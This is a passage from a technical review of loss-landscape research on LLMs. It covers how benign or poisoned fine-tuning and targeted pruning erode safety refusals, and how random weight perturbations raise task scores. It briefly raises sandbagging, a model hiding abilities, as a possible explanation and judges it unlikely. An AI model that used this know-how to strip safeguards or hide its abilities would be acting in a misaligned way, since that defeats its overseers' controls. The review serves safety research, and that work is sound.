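Later work has mostly used VISAGE to grade models after training. For example, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare defences on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. This doesn't test whether a model's score before training predicts how much the training will damage its safety.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, contains some evidence on that point. The researchers averaged over 100 random directions instead of three and used a version of Llama Guard to judge the replies. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.7, so Qwen should have been more resistant. They trained both on 3,000 harmless instructions and answers, chosen at random from a public dataset.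 Qwen's ASR rose to 12.7% and Llama's to 9.8%. Qwen also did worse when they chose the 3,000 examples in two other ways.

The order of the two models reversed in a longer experiment, where they learned four harmless datasets in turn. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for Llama. Bach and colleagues write that models with higher initial scores need more harmful data to break, but their two comparisons gave opposite results.

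They also set the range of α separately for each model, which makes scores hard to compare between models. In the invented curve above, shrinking the range from ±0.5 to ±0.3 would raise the plain average over all points from 54.5 to 85.7. Within one model, higher scores went with lower ASRs after training. Qwen's final scores of 65.5, 57.0 and 48.8 corresponded to ASRs of 5.8%, 12.7% and 18.4%. This is partly to be expected, since a model that complies more often at its own weights will usually do so at nearby weights too.

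A fairer test would use models that differ in their safety training but as little as possible otherwise. *LoX* (2025) describes a series of such models, aligned with different amounts of data and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 33% for the model aligned with 22,500 examples and 15% for the one aligned with 65,600. If VISAGE predicts resistance, scores taken before the fine-tuning should correctly rank all the models by their ASR afterwards.

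Other work questions whether to use random directions at all. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two chosen directions in Llama 2. One was the alignment direction, which is the difference between the chat model's weights and the pre-trained model's, and the other came from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a long stretch of the alignment direction but quickly stopped refusing harmful requests along the other, so they call the region a "narrow safety basin".

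Yang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their measurement. They found that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and concluded that perpendicular movement endangers safety. But random noise is also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and models tolerate a good deal of it. Something more specific must make the harmful direction dangerous.

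*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) replaces the average over random directions with a slope along a chosen direction V. Its directional sensitivity is the safety score at α + 0.1 minus the score at α − 0.1, divided by 0.2. If the safety score fell from 90 to 70 between those two points, the sensitivity would be −100 per unit of movement. Unlike VISAGE, this measure can distinguish a harmful direction from a harmless one, but someone has to choose the direction first.

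## The view that harm lies in a few sharp directions

A third view of the region around a model holds that refusals usually depend on a small, sensitive subspace, and that the basin's radius in all other directions hardly matters. If so, training can do harm over a short distance when its path moves into that subspace. A score averaged over random directions is then a poor measure of safety, because only a few directions are dangerous.

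Max Springer and his co-authors have developed this idea into a mathematical theory. The theory centres on the Alignment Instability Condition, a set of three properties that together are meant to guarantee damage. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, summarise it in an abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*.

### Why a random update should do little harm

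The theory measures curvature with the Fisher information matrix, F. Multiplying the gradient of an answer's log-probability by itself gives a table with one row and one column per weight, and F is the average of these tables over answers. Near the aligned weights θ*, the loss of safety from a displacement δ is about ½δᵀFδ, the earlier quadratic formula with F in place of the Hessian. The formula has no gradient term because Springer's group assume that the aligned model already gives the ideal distribution of answers, so any change to that distribution makes it worse. They also offer a weaker assumption, roughly that the formula gives a lower bound on the loss of safety.

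As in the earlier toy model, a random move lies almost entirely outside a small subspace. The smaller model in the group's experiments has 1.7 billion weights. If 100 directions were sensitive, only about 0.02% of a random move's length would fall within the subspace they span. Fine-tuning would therefore do almost no damage if it moved weights at random. In practice, a hundred harmless examples can be enough to break a model's refusals, so something in training must steer the weights towards the sensitive subspace.

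### The three parts of the condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector inside the sensitive subspace. The condition holds when:

1. Sensitivity is low-rank. The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The first step nearly misses the subspace, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
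3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into the subspace. Formally, ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ, where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

The argument depends on the third part. The gradient changes as the weights move, and (∇g)g describes how. A task's gradient can therefore start out perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety and still turn towards those directions.

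### From t² to t⁴

Gradient descent with very small steps follows θ′(t) = −g(θ(t)), where t is training time, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Differentiating once more gives θ″ = −(∇g)θ′ = (∇g)g. Up to terms of order t³, the path is therefore

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + ½t² (∇g)g

The first term lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the second lies partly inside it. Once the second term's part outgrows the small part of the first, the drift within the subspace, weighted by curvature, grows as ½γt². The damage is half the square of this drift, or γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16.

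An example with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose the safety loss is ½ · 100 · y², which ignores x, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At x = y = 0 the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, and y grows as about ½t², where t is training time. At t = 0.1, y is 0.005 and the safety loss is 0.00125. At t = 0.2, y is 0.02 and the safety loss is 0.02, 16 times as large. If the first step had pointed along the sensitive direction, y, then y would have grown in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would only have quadrupled the loss.

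Springer's group use t⁴ growth to explain why refusals seem to survive the first steps of fine-tuning and then fail abruptly. A curve that grows as t⁴ looks flat at first and then steep, even though it has no threshold.

They also argue that it undermines defences that keep training out of a sensitive subspace found at the start. The toy example partly supports this. A defence that checked only the first gradient would find nothing to remove, but one that deleted the y part of every step would work perfectly, because y would never leave zero. The theorem covers unconstrained training, so it doesn't show that such a defence must fail. The defence would fail only if the sensitive subspace itself rotated as the weights moved. Springer's group say that it does, but their extended proof treats rotation as a correction that must stay small and not as a cause of damage.

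### How much the theorem guarantees

Springer's group call the damage inevitable, but they mean this only for a model and a task that meet the condition. Turbal and colleagues state the claim more carefully, as sufficient conditions under which a fixed first-order protection can fail. The result is also a lower bound for the early part of training, under idealised gradient descent. It doesn't cover long training runs, or the momentum and adaptive step sizes that developers normally use.

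The proof also has a gap, so the fourth-power rate is plausible but not yet guaranteed. The quadratic formula for damage has an error of order t³, which at t = 0.01 is a hundred times larger than t⁴, so the error could exceed the quantity that the theorem is supposed to bound. If the first step has no component in the subspace and F is exactly zero outside it, the cubic error along that step can be ruled out, because damage measured from an ideal model can't be negative. Errors of order t⁴ would remain, and they could add to the damage or cancel some of it.

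A bigger problem for applying the theory is that Springer's group did not measure the curvature coupling γ in any real model. They say doing so still takes too much computation. Without it, nobody can tell whether a given fine-tuning run meets the condition.

### Spectra and the Overlap Score

The experiments used two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B from Alibaba and LLaMA-3.2-3B from Meta. To test the first part of the condition, Springer's group took gradients on 100 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, compressed them with a random projection, and computed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The Fisher eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer.

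The method itself accounts for some of the apparent concentration of harm in a few sharp directions. A Fisher matrix averaged over 100 answers has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many directions the model depends on. Only how steeply the eigenvalues fall within those 100 is evidence of concentration.

The group then proposed an Overlap Score to tell dangerous fine-tuning runs from safe ones. They compress the weight change ΔW to a vector v in the same way and compute vᵀFv, which is twice the damage that the quadratic formula predicts. Doubling the length of the weight change quadruples the score, so a high score can result from a larger change as well as a more harmful direction.

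They fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, either by training all the weights or by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' replies to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Group's label | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
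|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | benign | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | benign | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | benign | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | seemingly benign | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | seemingly benign | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
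| Bad medical advice | seemingly benign | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm. Springer's group suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture.

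The other failure is more damaging. The 100 selected Alpaca examples look harmless, but earlier researchers had picked them because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. Full training on them made both models far less safe, yet their Overlap Score didn't clearly stand out from those of the benign sets. The label "seemingly benign" doesn't fit the bad medical advice well, since a developer could spot it by reading it. The selected Alpaca set is therefore the only case in the table where a developer would learn something new from a geometric warning.

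Qwen3 also became nearly as harmful after fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary mathematics problems (3.42) as on the selected Alpaca examples (3.68). Since the group report low overlap for the benign sets, the overlap score seems not to have predicted this either. Their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness isn't quite right, because fine-tuning LLaMA with LoRA on SamSum or GSM8K left its harmfulness unchanged.

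None of this tests whether the training path curves. The Overlap Score uses only the final weight change, so a run that headed into the sensitive subspace from the first step would look the same as one that turned into it later.

### What happens to curvature during benign training

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested concentration better by comparing refusals with answers to science questions. They computed a Fisher matrix from 100 examples of each, so the limit on rank affected both equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the total over the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than answering science questions does.

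Their next finding fits the theory less well. Extra safety training flattened the loss landscape for refusals, making its curvature about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 Alpaca examples then increased the curvature of one module in the last layer by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, compared with 1.2 for science. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0% to 59.6%.

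Guo and colleagues see this renewed sharpness as the mechanism of the collapse, but it could just as well be a symptom. Their Fisher matrix averages the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and those gradients shrink towards zero as the refusal becomes certain. Safety training makes refusals more certain and so lowers the measured curvature. Anything that makes refusals less likely will tend to raise it again.

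One experiment by Guo and colleagues bears on the second and third parts of the condition. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to the gradient of harmful training still brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples. This could happen if the training path starts in a harmless direction and then bends, or if the first step damages refusals without resembling harmful training. They did not trace the path to find out which happened.

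Curvature may not be needed to explain the loss of alignment. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes changes in alignment to whether the training examples are closer to the model's own aligned answers or to its non-aligned ones. It also predicts that a model that has lost its alignment will relearn it faster than it first learned it. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example run, although they did not compare this with the original speed of learning.

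### AsFT and the perpendicular directions

The narrow safety basin described by Yang and colleagues is a second version of this view, based on measured directions instead of a theorem. Llama 2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one before the model became unsafe. The ratio was 44 for Qwen 2 and 67 for Gemma 2.

A sensitive subspace would explain why moving the weights perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous in harmful fine-tuning but mostly tolerable when the movement is random noise. The perpendicular space has billions of dimensions, and a few can be steep while the rest are flat. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights along the steep ones because it rewards the answers that safety training suppressed. Random noise is spread across all the dimensions, so little of it falls along the steep ones. The basin would then be narrow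 along the harmful directions but not along most other perpendicular ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that harmful directions are special because they are even closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than random ones are. The average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.00063 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random directions. But plain noise over 7 billion weights should give a cosine of about 0.00001. Either their random directions weren't plain noise or they calculated the cosine over far fewer numbers. Compared with plain noise over all the weights, the harmful updates would be about 60 times more aligned.

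Their training method, AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning), which Yang and colleagues published with the AI conference AAAI in 2026, adds a penalty for perpendicular movement:

total loss = task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

C⊥ removes the part of the weight change along the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main test used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 on 1,000 news-classification examples, a tenth of them replaced with harmful ones. The model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of malicious requests after ordinary training and 4.0% after AsFT, with 84.3% accuracy on the news task in both cases. When the training task was mathematics problems, the unsafe rates were 56.0% and 14.4%. With no harmful examples in the news data, the rate after ordinary training was only 2.4%, so these results mostly concern poisoned data rather than benign fine-tuning.

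It isn't clear that AsFT works because of the alignment direction. If that is a single direction among billions, penalising movement in every direction perpendicular to it is almost the same as penalising distance from the starting weights. When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, safety did not improve. That result would also fit if AsFT works by limiting distance, because fine-tuning hardly moves the weights in any one direction chosen in advance. A variant that restricts movement only in harmful directions gave 9.0% unsafe answers, averaged over five dataset sizes, compared with 3.2% for AsFT and 14.8% for ordinary training, so restricting more directions helped more.

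However, Lisa, an existing defence that also limits how far the weights drift, did considerably worse than AsFT in the same tests. The tests did not compare AsFT with a plain distance penalty of equal strength.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning pulls a model back along one persistent direction set early in its training. The harmful updates that Yang and colleagues measured barely move the model along the alignment line. If the proposal is right, either the persistent direction is not the alignment line, or harmless and harmful training damage the model along different directions.

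### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a small subspace responsible for safety and nothing else in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, and didn't find one. If such a subspace existed, a developer could exclude it from further training without losing anything.

They took the difference in weights between each aligned model and its base model and split it into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the difference each accounts for. They treated the top directions as the candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in that subspace.

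Harmful updates had no more of their length in the subspace spanned by the alignment update's main directions than in a random subspace of the same size. The part inside this subspace had an unusually large effect on both mathematics and harmfulness. In a separate comparison, the main directions of the harmful updates overlapped more with those of the mathematics updates than with those of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are useful for learning in general.

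Their figures for mixed data are less even than this suggests. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers raised its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the top half of the alignment directions preserved 45% of the rise in harmfulness but 14% of the gain in accuracy. Keeping a random half preserved 27% of the rise in harmfulness and the same 14% of the gain in accuracy. Harm may be slightly more concentrated in the alignment directions than mathematics is, although 14% of the accuracy gain is about one percentage point, which is within the noise.

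The finding does not refute the Alignment Instability Condition, because Ponkshe and colleagues define their subspace by ranking directions by how far the weights moved, while Springer's group rank them by curvature. Training may hardly move the weights along a very steep direction, since a tiny adjustment is enough to reach the best value, so a ranking by movement could put that direction near the bottom.

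The theory also does not require the sensitive subspace to affect only safety. If mathematical ability depends on the same steep directions, refusals are just as fragile, but protecting those directions is a worse defence because it would also block useful learning.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. According to *Safety at One Shot* (2026), gradients from different refusal examples fall into nearly the same small subspace, so a single example can replace a whole batch when repairing a model. This supports low-rank sensitivity but doesn't show whether useful gradients also fall in that subspace. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) acknowledges that safety and general learning are heavily entangled. It also lists several current defences that still restrict training to supposedly safe subspaces, including SafeAnchor, which combines Fisher-based limits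 with additional corrective training.

Some of the clearest evidence for small subspaces concerns activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, and may not carry over to weights. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines steering, or adding a fixed vector to the activations to change behaviour. A standard steering vector cut a Qwen model's refusals from 78% to 36%, but the same vector without its component along the sharp directions raised them to 98% instead. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented training on a narrow bad behaviour from causing broad misbehaviour, but removing the same subspace from the weight gradients had no effect.

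Springer's group prove a loose link between the two spaces. If the relevant signals occupy r dimensions in a layer of width d, the Fisher matrix for a d × d weight matrix has rank at most r × d. For r = 10 and d = 2,048, the bound is 20,480 directions in one weight matrix, which is a small share of its 4.2 million but far more than a few.

### Evidence from deleting weights

Pruning can also help identify which weights refusals depend on. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models by the size of the weight times its gradient. This score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They scored the weights once for refusals and once for general instructions, then deleted weights that scored high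 for refusals but not for general instructions.

Deleting about 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while the average score on six general tests changed little. Wei and colleagues got a similar result by removing about 2.5% of the ranks, the simple components that add up to each weight matrix.

The result shows that refusals can fail separately from other abilities, but it does not show that moving the weights a short distance is enough. Deleting 3% of 7 billion weights sets 210 million of them to zero. If their typical size were 0.02, this would move the model a distance of about 290, further than the 251 covered by random noise of σ = 0.003. The deletion is so harmful because of which weights it removes. Springer's group, citing this work, note that deleting a random 3% has a negligible effect.

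How much pruning changes a model's refusal rate, and even whether the rate falls or rises, depends on how researchers choose the weights. In *Imprint Reader* (2026), pruning Qwen3-14B at a budget of 0.5% to weaken its refusals lowered the rate only from 57.9% to 55.4%. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning meant to remove unsafe behaviour raised refusals from 55.7% to 93.2%.

Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning. This helped only when fine-tuning made small changes to the model. They suggest that training creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. The defence would also fail if the sensitive subspace rotated during fine-tuning, because the frozen weights would no longer be the ones that matter for safety. Repeating the pruning analysis on a fine-tuned model that still refuses some harmful requests would show whether those refusals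 depend on the frozen weights or on others.

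## The view that nearby weights hold many specialised models

The three views so far describe how much damage a change to the weights does. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola looked instead for random changes that help. They report that many small perturbations of a large pre-trained model's weights raise its score on one task while lowering its scores on others, and they call the region around such a model's weights a thicket of specialists. Around small models, helpful perturbations are so rare that finding one requires a guided search such as gradient descent.

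The method based on this idea raises test scores, and other groups have reproduced the improvement. The dispute is over whether it comes from better models nearby or from having fifty slightly different models vote.

### Counting the perturbations that help

Gan and Isola define the solution density of a task as the share of random perturbations that raise the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

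Here ε is Gaussian noise of scale σ, added to the weights θ. If 30 of 1,000 perturbed models beat the original by at least five percentage points, δ(0.05) is 0.03.

The density of specialised models has been measured around Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.001 per weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, this noise has a length of 84, a third of the 251 that Chen and colleagues take as the basin radius of Qwen2.5-7B, so any specialists found this way lie well inside the basin.

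The share of perturbed versions that matched the original model rose steadily with model size. Of 500 perturbed versions of the smallest model, almost none matched the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. For the largest model, the shares were 64% on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown.

These shares include ties, so a perturbation that does nothing also counts. Suppose noise lowers a task's score by a points on average, with a standard deviation of b points. If the changes follow a bell curve, the density at margin m is Φ(−(m + a)/b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With b = 2, reducing the average damage from 4 points to 0.5 raises δ(0) from 2% to 40%. It also raises the density at every larger margin, even though the perturbed models differ from each other no more than before. The density may therefore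 rise with model size mainly because larger models tolerate this much noise better. A share above 50% needs another explanation, such as many ties or a small fault that most perturbations happen to fix.

### Specialists or chance?

To find out whether the same perturbations help everywhere, Gan and Isola scored 500 of them on seven tasks. Four are mathematical (Countdown, GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench). The others are programming (MBPP), putting the sentences of a story in order (ROCStories) and sorting chemical reactions into ten classes (USPTO). They ranked the perturbations on each task, computed the correlation Cⱼₖ between the rankings for tasks j and k, and defined the spectral discordance as

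D = 1 − (average of Cⱼₖ over all pairs of different tasks)

D is 0 when all tasks rank the perturbations identically and 1 when the rankings are unrelated. With seven tasks, it can reach 7/6, or about 1.17, if perturbations that improve performance on some tasks reduce it on others. D rose with model size, which Gan and Isola take as evidence of specialised models.

Chance could produce the same trend. The models' answers were sampled at temperature 1, so even a single fixed model would score slightly differently each time. If perturbing the weights left a large model's abilities unchanged, the rankings would be random and D would be about 1. In a small model, where perturbations harm every ability at once, the rankings would agree and D would be low. Only a D clearly above 1 would require real trade-offs. Ranking the perturbations separately on two halves of the same task would also help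 distinguish specialists from lucky draws, because only true specialists should keep their rank across both halves.

### RandOpt

If specialists are common, finding them should take no more than guessing. Gan and Isola tested this with a method they call RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 random perturbations of the original weights, with σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training examples from one task.
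3. Keep the 50 models with the highest scores.
4. For each new question, collect an answer from all 50 and return the most common one.

They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods, and with evolution strategies (ES). ES also scores random perturbations, but it combines the scores into one small step and then repeats the process. All the methods had the same training compute. These are the percentages for the Qwen2.5 chat model with 3 billion weights:

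| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with a 50-answer vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.5 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| MBPP | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| ROCStories | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
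| USPTO | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

RandOpt beats PPO, GRPO and plain ES on all four mathematical tasks, but ES beats it on the other three. The comparison favours RandOpt, which takes a vote over 50 answers per question while the other methods give one. When ES also uses voting, it beats RandOpt on four of the seven tasks.

Most of RandOpt's gain comes from the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B solved 10.8% of Countdown problems, the single best perturbed model solved 10.7%, and the vote of 50 solved 63.6%. Voting can raise accuracy this much when correct models give the same answer and the errors are spread over many answers. If each of 50 models has a 20% chance of being right, and the wrong answers spread evenly over 40 values, the right answer gets about ten votes and each wrong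 one about one, so the vote is almost always right even though most of the models are wrong.

Some of the gain also comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer after a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects a correct number in the wrong place. In one run with the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the vote reached 86.7%. Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points of this to questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points to questions it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounts for 61% of the newly accepted answers. But these figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, while the main results give its score as 79.8%, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 79.8% to 87.1% comes from formatting.

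They also considered whether noise might be restoring abilities that a model had learned to hide, a behaviour known as sandbagging. They think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improves the OLMo-3 base model, whose training data and methods are public.

Later variants change parts of the method. *Iterative RandOpt* trains a single model on the answers of the top models, then repeats the process from that model. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) keeps the selection and the vote but sets the noise scale separately for different groups of weights.

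### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested how much of the model the noise has to change. Perturbing one component of the first layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, recovered at least 85% of RandOpt's gain on Countdown. They then left every weight unchanged and added noise only to the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

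Each of their perturbations is a list of random numbers, one per vocabulary token, that stays the same for every question and every position in the answer. At the scale they used for OLMo, a number one standard deviation above zero multiplies its token's odds by about 7.4. Each perturbed model therefore consistently favours some tokens over others. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

On MATH-500, the original OLMo model scored 63.3%. With 1,000 perturbations to choose from, weight noise raised this to 74.7% and logit noise to 81.3%. But weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 perturbations, so most of the gap between the two methods came from the size of the search. A fairer comparison uses Gan and Isola's own code, with 5,000 perturbations of each kind. The last column shows the results of a vote over 50 random samples from the unperturbed model, with no selection.

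| Task (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct) | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, logit noise and weight noise were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases. Logit noise was better in three of the remaining cases and worse in three.

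The plain-vote result is harder to reconcile with the thicket view. Gan and Isola had reported that a plain vote raised the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's score on Countdown only from 10.0% to 12.8%. Dufour and colleagues used the released code and data and got 56.1% from a plain vote and 53.5% from weight noise.

Selection still matters for weaker models. On Countdown, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 24.9% with a plain vote, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with logit noise. Selection can help because each perturbation is fixed, so a useful behaviour found on the 200 examples carries over to new questions.

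Some of these habits are trivial. On the chemistry task, both kinds of noise brought all three Qwen models to 31.9%, exactly the score a model would get by always naming the most common class. Two of the three had started at 6% or 7%. On MATH-500, raising the limit on answer length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was enough to take the original OLMo model from 51.0% to 63.3%. Under the lower limit, a perturbed model that gave shorter answers could be mistaken for a specialist in mathematics.

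Small weight noise resembles logit noise because, to first order, a weight perturbation ε changes the logits by Jε, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. In OLMo at σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases where noise changed the model's top token. The figure fell to 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006, the range in which Chen and colleagues saw their models collapse. Well inside the basin, noise seems to act mostly by shifting the logits almost linearly, but this no longer holds at the basin's edge.

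Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's success does not imply that weight space contains specialised models, since the same success is possible with frozen weights. They explicitly leave open whether useful structure exists near the trained weights. Their language experiments also only cover models with up to 7 billion weights, while the highest solution densities were in models with 32 billion.

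The two positions are also closer than they seem, because a fixed logit bias is a change of weights in any model whose output layer has a bias term. They disagree about whether the nearby models do better because they reason differently or only because they have different habits of wording and format.

### Looking for a better single model

Voting cannot explain an improvement in one model that answers each question once, but luck in the selection can. The best perturbed OLMo model gained 11 points on the 200 Countdown examples used to choose it and only 2.4 points on new ones. If every perturbed model had a two-thirds chance on each question, the standard error over 200 questions would be 3.3 points, and the best of 1,000 would score about 11 points too high by luck alone. (Real perturbed models agree on many questions, which makes the effect smaller.)

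*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports modest gains from choosing the best of 1,000 random perturbations. Accuracy on new questions rose from 61.5% to 66.1% on GSM8K for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 15.5% to 18.9% on Countdown for one with 3 billion. On MATH-500 it fell slightly. A guided search once found a strong specialist near the original model that solved 34.5% of the Countdown problems, but such specialists were rare, and later runs never found that region again.

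Better evidence for structure in the weights comes from Zhang and colleagues, who combined high-scoring perturbations into a single update. They counted perturbations more heavily if they pointed the same way, and accepted an update only if it also helped on held-out examples. Across five models and five tasks, the updated models beat the originals by an average of 8.1 points, with average gains of 21 points on Countdown and 5 on the other four tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, giving one answer per question, went from 10.8% to 42.3% on Countdown.

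They also split the best perturbations for each model and task into two halves and compared the main directions of each half. In all 25 cases, the halves overlapped more than random subspaces would, but they shared an average direction in only 10. The noise might have caused some of this overlap. According to an erratum to *Neural Thickets*, the original code gave weight matrices of the same shape identical noise. This hardly affected RandOpt's scores, but it would put repeated patterns into any set of perturbations, including ones that didn't help. For any study that reused the code, running the same test on randomly chosen perturbations would show whether the noise caused some of the overlap.

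### Actualizing regions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose an explanation for when random search succeeds. They borrow Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity (potentiality) and exercising it (actuality). On their account, a pre-trained model already has the capacity for most tasks, and adaptation only has to move the model into a state where it uses that capacity.

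Their main evidence comes from a "shift adapter", which adds a fixed vector to the activations after each layer, regardless of the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, it averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. They call the set of shifts that produce a behaviour its actualizing region. Typically, a shift kept at least half its effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained length, or when turned by up to 50 degrees.

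If random weight noise finds specialists by landing in these regions, it should succeed more often where the regions are wide. Gröger and colleagues tested this by drawing 300 perturbations at each of several noise scales for each of the 18 models. They kept the 20 that scored best on 32 examples and retested those on 64 others. They counted a perturbation as an expert if the perturbed model still gained at least ten percentage points on the retest and wrote fluently.

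On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested models passed, or four confirmed experts per 300 draws. The rate ranged from 87% for the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 3% or less for ten of the 18 models. On nine simpler behaviours, such as replying in French or copying the input, only 1.3% passed.

Region width predicted success. The search found an expert for none of the model–behaviour pairs in the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% of those in the widest quarter. This is a correlation. A ten-point gain on 64 questions is also only seven more correct answers, so a few of the experts may be due to chance. The widths are measured in activations, so they don't directly measure distances between weights.

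Gröger and colleagues also linked the experts to the regions more closely by training shift adapters on the GSM8K experts' answers. The adapters kept 48% of the experts' improvement, so a constant shift could reproduce about half of what those perturbations did. This fits the logit result, since a fixed bias on the logits is also a constant shift, applied at the end of the model.

### How a flat average hides gains and losses

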